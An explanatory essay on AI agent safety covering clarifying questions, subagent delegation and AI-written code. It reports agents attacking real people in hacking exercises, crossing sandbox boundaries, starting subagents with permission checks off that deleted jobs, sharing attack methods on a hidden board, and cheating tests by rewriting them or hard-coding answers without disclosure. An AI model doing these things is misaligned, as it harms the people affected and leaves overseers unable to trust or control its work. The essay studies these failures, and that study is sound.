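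The missing filters explain why nothing blocked the attacks, but the models still had their alignment training when they chose to attack. The victims were also real, so in this respect the incidents are better evidence than most safety tests, in which a model can harm only imaginary people.

Similar behaviour occurs outside hacking exercises. Anthropic built simulated tasks in general programming, data engineering and running computer systems that a model could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and Sonnet 4.6, an older model, in 70%, while the newer Mythos 5.1 never did. The October cases came from ordinary web tasks and, in some instances, from Anthropic's own use of its models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Anthropic's risk report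 on Opus 4.6 also described the model aggressively acquiring access tokens in pilot use inside the company and, in rare cases, sending unauthorised emails to complete tasks.

The objection is stronger against the rates researchers measured afterwards. In Anthropic's simulated version of the hacking incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. But the AI model running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and in every harmful run Mythos 5 had correctly reasoned that the surroundings or the people were fake. The 82% is therefore not an estimate of how likely an agent is to misbehave at work.

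Järviniemi and colleagues examined how much weight to give a model's statement that its surroundings are fake. They added up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With more of this evidence, the model more often said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question's wording, since only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when asked simply whether the maintainer was real.

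These experiments were simulations too, and the models may have noticed. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. They still recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 said it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet.

Ordinary work can also include an impossible task or unclear permission, though Anthropic does not know how often the two occur together. A coding agent faces a mild version of the same situation if it finds at two in the morning that its password has expired and a colleague's password is still in the old notes.

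## When an agent should ask, and why it often does not

The agent with the expired password could ask somebody for a new one. That would be a request for permission, because the agent already has a plan and needs someone to allow it. A clarifying question asks what the person wants. If the ticket company tells an agent to delete inactive customer accounts, the agent could ask, "Does inactive mean no purchase for two years, or for five?" If it instead asks for permission with "May I delete these 4,000 accounts?", a manager who says yes may never learn that the agent used the two-year cutoff. A progress report, such as "I have checked half the accounts", needs no answer. An agent that writes "the database is read-only, so I can't do this" is returning a task it could not complete.

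An agent can ask for clarification only if it notices that something is unclear. If it takes "inactive" to mean two years without considering any other reading, telling it to ask when unsure won't help, because it isn't unsure. The wording of a request can make a gap harder to notice. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed details from task instructions in several ways and found that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions. Deleting the detail entirely may have made the gap easier to notice.

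### The ask-or-guess rule

When an agent does notice a gap, it should ask if p × C > k, where p is the chance that its guess is wrong, C is the harm a wrong guess would do, and k is the burden of interrupting someone.

Suppose that if an agent deleted the wrong accounts, the staff would need six hours to restore them from a backup. Answering a question takes a person 10 minutes, including the time to get back to their own work. If the agent has a 10% chance of guessing wrong, guessing uses 36 minutes of staff time on average, so the agent should ask. The table changes one number at a time.

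| Chance of a wrong guess | Cost of a wrong guess | Average cost of guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 hours | 36 minutes | Ask |
| 2% | 6 hours | 7 minutes | Guess |
| 2% | 1,000 hours | 20 hours | Ask |

In the last row, the company has no backup, and rebuilding the accounts would take 1,000 hours. The break-even chance, k divided by C, falls from about 2.8% with a backup to one in 6,000 without one.

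A fixed rule such as "ask when less than 95% confident" would treat the last two rows alike. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that weighs the expected gain from a question against the effort of answering it. The method matched or beat hand-tuned confidence thresholds in tests ranging from guessing games to medical diagnosis.

The rule also means that a model that guesses more accurately should ask less often. If its chance of error falls from 10% to 2%, it should stop asking about the accounts that have a backup. But if the company then gives it jobs in which a wrong guess wastes 60 hours, guessing wastes 72 minutes on average, twice as much as with the old model on the smaller job. The new model guesses wrong a fifth as often, but each wrong guess wastes ten times as much time, so it should still ask.

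All of this depends on the agent's own estimate of p. An agent that puts its chance of error at 2% when it is really 10% will guess when it should ask. If it hasn't noticed the ambiguity at all, its estimate is effectively zero, and it will never ask under the rule.

### Waiting until morning

A question asked at 6 p.m. may get no answer until 9 a.m. the next day. If each hour of delay is as bad for the company as losing five minutes of staff time, the 15-hour wait adds the equivalent of 75 minutes, which raises the total for asking from 10 minutes to 85. Guessing then becomes the better choice in the first row of the table, but the agent should still wait in the last row.

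Often the agent can avoid the choice. It can mark the accounts as inactive without deleting any, so a wrong guess is easy to undo. Or it can continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

If an agent builds on a guess before asking, the answer may come too late to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) hid part of the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it at different points in the run. In one set of tool-use tasks, the missing part described the goal. Agents that had it from the start succeeded 80% of the time, and those that got it a tenth of the way through succeeded almost as often (78%). The rate fell to 50% when it came 30% of the way through and 44% when it came halfway through, close to the 40% for agents that never got it.

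When the missing detail was which data to use, agents succeeded less often with an answer very near the end (25%) than with no answer (33%), though the samples were small. In code-repair tasks with a missing rule or limit, even an answer 90% of the way through raised the success rate from 56% to 68%.

When the agents could choose whether and when to ask, they asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three.

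### How often Claude Code asks

On the most complex goals in Anthropic's February study, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. Anthropic had no count of the turns in which Claude Code should have asked, so 16.4% could be too many or too few. Some of the questions may also come from Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it starts work. The interruption rate leaves out any mistakes that people did not notice.

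Many of the agent's stops were for reasons other than clarification in the sense used here. It stopped over vague or incomplete requests 13% of the time, for missing passwords or access 12% of the time, and for approval 11% of the time. The most common reason people gave for interrupting the agent (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections. The agent could perhaps have asked for some of that context first.

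### Experiments with missing requirements

Researchers count the questions an agent fails to ask by hiding part of a complete set of instructions and letting the agent ask for what is missing. Another language model that has the hidden details usually answers.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on complete and shortened versions of 500 real software problems. When required to ask questions, every model solved significantly more of the shortened problems, by up to 74% in relative terms. Without encouragement, the models almost never asked. Claude Sonnet 4, told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, failed to ask on 44% of the incomplete problems. When told that questions were critical to success, it failed to ask on 18%, and it asked needlessly on only 3% of the complete ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever instructions it was given.

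Pu and colleagues tested five models from late 2025 on 285 incomplete versions of longer tasks. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from early 2026 on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps, most of which become apparent only during the work. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database without defining "quick."

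In *SWE-Clar*, the newest of these experiments, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) based 100 tasks on real freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. They told the agents to question a simulated client before writing any code. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed in the three newer studies. Pu and Trinh and their colleagues counted a task as complete if any of three attempts succeeded.

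| Study and task | Model | Could not ask | Could ask | Had full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, tool use | Claude Opus 4.5 | 47 | 78 | 100 |
| Pu and colleagues, code repair | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 79 | 96 |
| Pu and colleagues, code repair | GPT-5.2 | 69 | 91 | 88 |
| Trinh and colleagues, databases | Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0 | 39 | 91 |
| Trinh and colleagues, programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0 | 9 | 69 |
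| Li and colleagues, new software | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| Li and colleagues, new software | GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

Being able to ask usually helped a great deal, but it rarely made up for all the missing information. The code-repair rows show that a model that guesses well can still fall behind if it rarely asks. Sonnet 4.5 did better than GPT-5.2 when both had to guess. When they could ask, Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 11% of attempts and did not improve, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and overtook it.

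Trinh and colleagues chose tasks that agents could hardly ever complete by guessing, and an agent had to resolve every gap to pass, so the results look worse than they would for ordinary work. The share of gaps that agents asked about is more informative. Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of them in the database tasks and 35% in the programming tasks, while GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14% and 24%.

The models also failed for different reasons. The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Opus 4.6 sometimes did. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Better detection of gaps would not be enough to prevent failures like these.

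More capable models did better in the experiment by Li and colleagues. GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of the jobs, the most of the nine models tested, and also gave the best answers when questioned about what the client wanted. The agents could ask as many questions as they liked, but they stopped asking when the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. They could work out some of the rest from the files they had.

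A better harness can also help an agent identify the questions it needs to ask, without a better model. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that searches widely for possible questions and then filters out the unnecessary ones. With the same underlying model, this method found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code did.

### Why agents learn to guess

Most coding benchmarks have no user to answer questions. The agent receives a problem, changes the code, and passes or fails a set of tests. A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while asking a question scores nothing. Trinh and colleagues point out that an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement by luck gets the same score as one that would have asked.

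Benchmark designers also remove the need for agents to ask questions. *SpecBench* (2026) notes that SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of programming tasks, adds requirements to each task to make its specification unambiguous. This makes scoring fairer, but it also makes a high score weak evidence of how well an agent handles a vague one-line request.

Training that rewards only finished tasks gives a model the same incentive. The reward also depends on an automatic check. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen models, argues that any such check is only a proxy for what people intend. If the tests for the account-deletion job assume two years, an agent that guesses two years gets the full reward even if the manager meant five.

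The argument that such training makes agents worse at asking is stronger than the direct evidence for it. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a model on vague requests and rewarded it only for task success. They scored it partly on the share of sessions in which it spared the user effort, either by asking only easy questions or by getting the answer right without asking any. After training, that score fell slightly on a coding task, from 43.7% to 42.5%, and rose by two points on web research. The clearer harm was that, on both tasks, the model less often followed users' stated preferences about how it should interact with them.

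Adding rewards for good interaction raised the score on the coding task to 75.6%. The model learned to ask questions in every session where the coding request was vague, while still rarely asking when it was precise. Trinh and colleagues also improved a model's questions by rewarding those that addressed a real gap and penalising irrelevant or repeated ones. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. Developers can therefore train models to ask well, but only if they reward them for doing so.

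### The case against constant questions

People can't hand over work to an agent that asks about everything. Pu and colleagues write that questions interrupt people, delay the job and, if too frequent, reduce the user's trust. Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5 much more usable when its training penalised unnecessary questions.

Too many questions may also teach people to answer without thinking, as some seem to do with permission prompts. The ask-or-guess rule assumes that the answer is right. If a tired manager's replies correct only a quarter of the agent's wrong guesses, a question in the first row of the earlier table saves 9 minutes instead of 36, less than the 10 minutes it takes. A question that offers a choice, such as "Two years or five?", is at least harder to answer without thinking than a request for a yes.

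This is a good argument against bad questions, which Trinh and colleagues penalise by scoring agents on both the share of gaps they ask about and the share of their questions that are relevant. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5%.

People may welcome more questions than agents ask now. Sun and colleagues had 33 people with programming experience work with three agents. The agent trained to ask questions did so in 98% of sessions, and in 79% of cases people said the number was about right, though some complained that its questions were excessive or generic. People often said that GPT-5 asked too few. They rated the two agents about equally, although GPT-5 solved the problem more often (85% compared with 71%).

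An operator can also tell the agent how much its questions would burden the user. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 in one set of runs that the user was sitting with it, ready to answer, and in another that the user was a busy executive. With the busy executive, the agent asked 124 questions instead of 266 but kept about two thirds of the improvement from asking.

Asking everything at once spares people repeated interruptions and may also give better results. The two models that Li and colleagues tested both ways completed 49% and 39% of jobs when they asked all their questions before coding, but only 26% and 13% when they could also ask along the way. But the agent needs to look around before it asks. In the database tasks, Opus 4.6 asked about only 11% of the gaps when it had the instructions but could not explore the database. At the ticket company, an agent could search the customer records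 in the afternoon, ask what "inactive" means before the staff go home, and delete the accounts overnight.

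## Subagents, and what is lost when agents delegate to agents

The manager replies to the ticket company's agent that "inactive" means no purchase for five years, and that it should skip anyone with an open refund because the finance team still needs those customers' details to pay them. The customer records sit in five systems: the website, the payment records, the mailing list, the support desk and the phone app. To finish by morning, the agent starts five subagents, one for each system, but none of them has read the manager's reply.

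### One delegation, step by step

The orchestrator first splits the job by system. Only the payment records show who has an open refund, so the mailing-list subagent would have no way to follow the manager's rule, even if it received the rule word for word.

Splitting a job among subagents can also hide its purpose from them. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group called GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage by dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks for separate subagents. A subagent that saw the whole campaign might have refused to take part. Anderson uses the case in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* to argue that a group of agents can lack safety properties that its members have.

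Next, the orchestrator writes the instructions. "Skip customers with open refunds" is shorter without the reason, so the orchestrator can easily leave the reason out. The payment subagent then finds a customer who is disputing a charge, which isn't an open refund, though finance may have to pay this customer too. If the subagent has only the rule, it could follow it exactly and delete the account, whereas knowing the reason could help it work out that it should leave the account alone or ask.

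The subagents also need permissions. The manager approved deleting certain accounts, but the orchestrator's password opens the whole customer database. If every subagent gets that password, the only limit on each one's authority is what the orchestrator included in that subagent's instructions. A subagent should have no more authority than the agent that started it, and usually needs less. Anthropic points out in its account of containment that companies can use an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that can change a live system.

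A subagent also may not be able to tell whose authority an instruction carries. "The manager has approved this" looks the same whether or not it is true. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents in realistic settings, includes one case of agents complying with people who were not their owners and another of someone impersonating an owner.

Subagents sometimes end up with more freedom than anyone intended. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes an agent that an employee had given an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report by ai.rud.is, states that old instructions led the agent to start subagents with their permission checks switched off, and that one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic was not monitoring these subagents and discovered them only because of the deletions.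 It believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have prevented the subagents from skipping the checks.

Once the orchestrator starts the five subagents, they work at the same time, and it can't observe their work. Some may keep running after it finishes, which matters when someone needs to stop them.

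Finally, information can be lost when subagents report their results. Suppose the mailing-list subagent could not match 60 addresses to a payment record and deleted them anyway. Its transcript shows this, but its summary reads "Removed all inactive customers from the mailing list." The orchestrator combines five such summaries and tells the manager that the job is done. *Agents of Chaos* describes several cases in which agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system contradicted the report. A manager who doubts such a report can check the mailing list, but an orchestrator may base its next step on the report without checking.

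### The arithmetic of thirty handoffs

Small losses add up when agents delegate to other agents. Suppose one agent starts five subagents, and each of those starts five more. There are then 31 agents (1 + 5 + 25) and 30 handoffs, because every agent except the first gets its instructions from another agent. If a constraint has a 95% chance of surviving each handoff, the chance that it survives all 30 is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Each of the 25 agents at the bottom level is two handoffs from the top, so its chance of receiving the constraint is 0.95², or about 90%. On average, about 2.4 of those 25 agents work without it.

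The table compares this arrangement with simpler ones, using the same 95%.

| Arrangement | Handoffs | Chance that every agent has the constraint | Average number of agents without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| One agent starts 5 | 5 | 77% | 0.25 |
| One agent starts 30 | 30 | 21% | 1.5 |
| One agent starts 5, which start 25 | 30 | 21% | 2.7 |

The last two rows have the same number of agents, but the extra level nearly doubles the number that miss the constraint. It also concentrates the losses, because when a middle agent never receives the constraint, none of its five subagents does either. There is a 23% chance that this happens to at least one of the five middle agents.

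These results depend heavily on the made-up 95%. If the constraint survived each handoff 99% of the time, all 31 agents would have it 74% of the time.

A person who reads only the top agent's transcript sees the work of one of the 31 agents. That transcript includes the instructions the top agent wrote, so the reader can check five of the 30 handoffs. The other 25 are in the middle agents' transcripts.

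An operator can have the harness copy a fixed set of rules into every agent's instructions, so that no agent has to pass them on. But the set would not include something like the manager's remark about refunds, which came up in the middle of the job. An agent may also stop following a rule it has received, as Mythos 5 often did within three turns in Anthropic's reruns. And copying preserves bad instructions too, such as the outdated ones that caused the subagents in the Risk Report to run without permission checks.

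The calculation assumes that each handoff fails independently of the others, which is doubtful if the same model writes all 30 sets of instructions. At the other extreme, all the handoffs would succeed or fail together, with a 95% chance that every subagent has the constraint and a 5% chance that none does. Fewer subagents would miss it on average (1.5 instead of 2.7), but any failure would affect all 30. A failure would also be easier to notice, because any subagent's transcript would show it.

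### Why copies of one model fail together

Agents built on the same model differ only in the text they have read and the software around them, whereas employees with the same job also bring different training and experience. Anthropic found that when the text and software are similar too, agents tend to act alike even when they have a huge range of options. For example, 18 of 30 agents named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects hit similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

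Agents that share a bad strategy can bring down a system, which is far more harmful than sharing a branch name. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly began running programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. If only one agent had done this, it might have got its jobs through faster. Limiting each agent's requests would have helped. Anthropic also suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but cautions that this depends on their instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

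Similarity also makes agents less useful as checks on one another. Five subagents that reviewed the list of accounts before the deletion would be no better than one if they all missed the same errors. Anderson therefore recommends always monitoring an agent with a different model, ideally one from a different model family.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude. But the five subagents at the ticket company would share a model, a harness and most of their instructions.

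### What groups of agents get wrong

Agents that depend on each other's work also have to coordinate. Anthropic gave each team of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, using a shared forum and code repository. Larger teams merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the share fell most steeply for the two oldest models. In the 80-agent teams, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but most were never merged. The pull requests often conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them.

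Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided the conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, both shared a good deal of code and merged most of its changes. Assigning roles to teams or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, so a high merge rate doesn't prove that the work was good.

A second experiment tested whether groups use what their members know. Four agents had to choose between two options, for instance in hiring or buying property. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while each fact that favoured the right one was known to only one agent. At the ticket company, four subagents might all report that a payment provider is cheap and popular when only one has discovered that it cannot issue refunds.

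Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time over 400 trials. Groups of the other models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss, because they kept returning to the facts they all knew. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups failed because an agent didn't share a fact only it had, or shared it and the others gave it too little weight.

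An orchestrator faces the opposite problem when one of its subagents sends false reports. In a third experiment, an agent made decisions using reports from four sources, one of which lied at a set rate. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. So newer models are better both at spotting an unreliable source and at using a fact that only one agent knows. Telling the orchestrator to be more sceptical would help it reject false reports, but would also make it more likely to dismiss the one subagent that knows about the refunds.

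Agents can also come into open conflict with each other. In the experiment with three contradictory tasks, which Anthropic based on behaviour it had seen in real use, agents wrote scripts that repeatedly killed other agents' programs.

### Decisions that spread from agent to agent

Agents that work together can influence one another through anything they all read. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an essay on the Risk Report's lessons for engineers, describes an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a notebook. Anthropic asked them to find training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misaligned. A program scored the data they produced, and researchers rarely interacted with the agents directly.

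One agent judged that its work was, in effect, helping data get past safety monitoring. It accepted that this was legitimate research, but decided to stop looking for new methods and only polish old ones, and wrote the decision in the notebook. Other agents read it and did the same. The scores still looked normal. Three days later, someone checking why progress was slow read the notebook and found that several agents had given up the main part of the task.

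The agent didn't hide its decision, but the decision became the group's policy without any person or orchestrator approving it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi doubts that the agent's unease was a fault, since Anthropic had asked for new ways of making models misaligned. He argues that Claude should be free to refuse such work, but should say so openly. An open refusal would have let the researchers consider the problem on the first day.

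The evidence for this episode and the deleted jobs comes from Anthropic's own investigation. METR's outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covers a different part of the report and is based only on the report itself.

Agents can spread recklessness in the same way that the notebook spread caution. Anderson reports that during the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's agents built a hidden message board out of file names in an internal system. They used attack methods that other agents had posted there, and one reasoned that it should continue because of "peers doing it". OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again. OpenAI believes that training agents to work as subagents was an important reason they deferred to other agents. If so, the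 deference that makes a subagent useful to its orchestrator also makes it more likely to follow other agents into bad behavior.

The strength of this effect is uncertain. Anderson notes that the agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring and weakened the models' refusals for the test. He also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is currently easy to limit. But agents can also go wrong together without communicating. Anderson points out that many of them may work in the same code base, where a single misleading file could affect them all.

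### Which agent was at fault

Suppose the ticket company discovers on Monday that it has deleted the record of a customer it owes £300. The payment subagent deleted the record, but the orchestrator had left the reason for the refund rule out of its instructions, and the manager had mentioned refunds but not disputed charges. Changing any one of these might have saved the record, so there may be no single agent at fault.

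An investigator can change a single handoff, rerun the job from that point on a copy of the data, and see whether the error goes away. Anthropic studied its hacking incidents similarly, by resuming the models' runs with altered information. Agents don't act identically every time, so the investigator needs many reruns. If the subagent deletes the record in 8 of 20 reruns with the original instructions and in none of 20 with the reason restored, the missing reason is a good explanation. The subagent still had a part in the error, since it left the record alone in the other 12 reruns with the original instructions.

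All of this requires records. To rerun a handoff, an investigator needs to know the exact instructions and permissions each agent received and which agent started which. In the case of the deleted jobs, records were missing, so even the subagent's aim was uncertain. Even with full records, reading each transcript separately may not be enough. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors examining one agent at a time fail when someone has divided a harmful job among several.

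The agents' own accounts may also become less useful. Anderson warns that if developers reward each agent for its apparent contribution to a group, agents may learn to claim too much credit or disguise their work so that others cannot take credit for it. Training that rewards brief messages between agents could make those messages harder for people to understand.

Finding the faulty handoff does not settle who is responsible for the damage. *Agents of Chaos* treats accountability, delegated authority and responsibility for harm as unresolved questions that need attention from lawyers and policymakers. Holding a subagent responsible would make little sense, since it cannot compensate the customer and may no longer exist. The ticket company set the agents to work, chose what they could access, and owes the customer the money. If the harness gave every subagent the full database password by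 default, its developer is partly responsible too.

Responsibility is harder to assign when no single decision looks unreasonable. In Anthropic's case, one employee set an open-ended task, someone had written instructions that later became outdated, and the monitoring had a gap. The agent need not have had bad aims. AI researcher Nate Soares, as relayed by thezvi, argues that an AI that is sloppy about starting subagents can do harm without counting as misaligned under Anthropic's definition, which excludes honest mistakes. A company can partly address this problem in advance by making one person responsible for everything an agent and its subagents do.

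### One agent or several

The simplest way to lose less information in handoffs is to have fewer of them. One agent working through the five systems in turn keeps the manager's exact words, sees the open refunds before it reaches the mailing list, and leaves one transcript. The experiment with the scattered facts supports this, since a single agent that knew everything beat every group. But one agent takes longer, and if it misunderstands the manager, it may make the same mistake in all five systems.

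Parallel work is most useful when the parts don't depend on each other. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. Using Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Agents that worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens.

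The comparison favors the coordinated group because the independent agents were restricted to the main directories, and about half of the flaws the coordinated group found were elsewhere. Within those directories, the two methods were about equally efficient. The two groups found only 12 of the same flaws, and the independent agents found nine that the coordinated group missed. If one agent missed a flaw, the others could still find different ones, whereas in the game-building teams one agent's change could make another's useless.

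The ticket company could have one agent decide which accounts to delete and several subagents delete them. The first agent would check every inactive customer against the payment records and list the exact account numbers to delete, leaving out anyone whom finance might still have to pay. The manager could look at a sample of the list before going home. Five subagents would then delete the listed accounts, each with access to one system and no need to know what counts as inactive. In the morning, an ordinary program could compare the list with the accounts that had disappeared.

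## AI-generated code that no one has fully read

The account deletion is over by morning, and a program can check the result. Code is harder to oversee because it keeps running after the agent that wrote it has stopped. Suppose the ticket company's agent fixed the apostrophe bug by stripping apostrophes from names before saving them. The website no longer crashes, all the tests pass, and a colleague merges the change. From then on, the website saves every ticket buyer named O'Brien as OBrien, even when no agent is running.

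Other code soon depends on the change. A month later, another agent writes a program that matches refunds to customers by the spelling in the database, so restoring the apostrophes would break the refunds. People may notice the missing apostrophes only on the night of a concert, when door staff compare tickets with passports. Stopping an agent doesn't remove code that people have already merged or end background jobs the agent left running.

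The colleague who reviewed the change had to check whether it passes the tests, does what the company wanted, and can be maintained. It passes because the test enters a name with an apostrophe and checks that the page loads. But the company wanted its customers' names stored correctly, and the change doesn't do that. The code is also harder to maintain if the agent pasted the same line into four files instead of writing one shared function, because the next programmer has to find all four. A program can check whether the tests pass in seconds, but the other two checks require someone to read the code and know what it is for.

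Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, describes AI-generated code in *Introducing FrontierCode* as becoming the dominant path to production. According to Anthropic, the payments company Stripe reported that Claude Fable 5 carried out a migration across a code base of 50 million lines in one day, which would have taken a team over two months by hand. Reading 50 million lines at one line a second would take a person about seven working years. A migration changes only some of those lines, but a reviewer can't be sure which of the others it affects. When there is more code than people can review, oversight, as *SpecBench* puts it, "collapses onto a single surface: the automated test suite."

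### Tests as the agent's definition of success

Whatever the programmer had in mind, the tests are the only part of it that a coding agent can check after every edit.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often AI agents cheat to pass tests. It alters the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written specification. In its simplest example, the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but one test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. A solution that follows the specification fails, so any agent that passes has cheated. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks drawn from real software projects when one test was wrong, but on only 2.9% of short algorithm problems. Some models rewrote the tests. Others added a line that returned the required answer for that one input, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison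 came out true.

Two studies from autumn 2026 ran similar experiments on newer models. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small tasks, such as recognising a palindrome, each with one wrong test. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, used the algorithm problems from *ImpossibleBench*. The table shows how often each model cheated when one test was wrong.

| Model | Small tasks, October | Algorithm problems, November |
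|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | not tested |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | not tested |

Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in one study and cheated on nearly half the tasks in the other. Some of the difference may be because the mistake in a palindrome test is easy to spot. The instructions also differed. A model with a clean record on one set of tasks may behave differently on a company's own code.

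Cheating also does not consistently rise or fall with capability. Sonnet cheated far more than the smaller Haiku and the larger Opus. On the 2025 tasks from real projects, more capable models generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. *EvilGenie* (2025) also found that cheating declined over time among Anthropic's reasoning models.

Agents sometimes cheat before any test has failed. In 16 of the 55 cheats that Ghosh analysed, the agent wrote the special case into its first version, before running any test. The number of failed test runs beforehand did not distinguish the agents that cheated from those that didn't.

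The agents' cheating is partly defensible because their instructions arguably conflicted. Ozer and Nti told them to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When one added sentence said that the specification takes priority, the agents did not cheat in any of 280 further attempts. In Ghosh's study, telling Sonnet not to write special cases for tests cut its cheating from 22 of 60 tasks to one, and warning it that a person would review the work cut it to six. Zhong and colleagues instead let agents hand an impossible task back to a person. On tasks from real projects whose tests contradicted each other, this option cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%, but it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

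An agent given contradictory orders should still disclose the contradiction. The three models that cheated in Ozer and Nti's main experiment recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time, but clearly disclosed it only 27% of the time. In Ghosh's study, Sonnet and Opus never mentioned a special case while they worked. When Ghosh then asked them and Haiku for a final report on what they had changed and why, the three models admitted all 55 cheats. Asking for such a report takes almost no effort, and a reviewer who has only the pull request should want one.

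### Programs that pass their tests and don't work

Deliberate cheating is rarer than code whose features work separately but fail together. *SpecBench* had agents build 30 programs, from a small text parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would, without adding new requirements. Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but one that built a database passed only 35% of the hidden ones. It had written the code for each kind of query separately, and the pieces couldn't share information.

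*SpecBench* counts the whole difference between visible and hidden scores as "reward hacking", which is a harsh term when a program's parts just don't work together. For the company that has to run the program, the term matters less than that its tests didn't reveal the problem.

Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. Among the worst runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size was only a rough predictor. More capable models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest ones tested, which newer models have since replaced, still had gaps.

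In the most extreme case, an agent was supposed to write a compiler, which translates a program into instructions a computer can run. Instead, it deliberately stored the correct outputs for the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. The result passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software that chose between the agent's attempts discarded that compiler and kept the table because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

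Adding tests sometimes narrows the gap. When agents building a database could also see tests that combined features, it fell from 35 points to 9. For the compiler, however, the gap grew by 25 points as agents struggled to satisfy more demands at once.

Even a large test suite has gaps that its users don't notice. Under continuous human supervision, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler that passed a standard suite of over 900 programs. The compiler then failed about 17% of the hidden tests in *SpecBench*, mostly because it accepted faulty programs it should have rejected, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so it never tested whether the compiler rejected faulty ones.

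### Whether a maintainer would merge it

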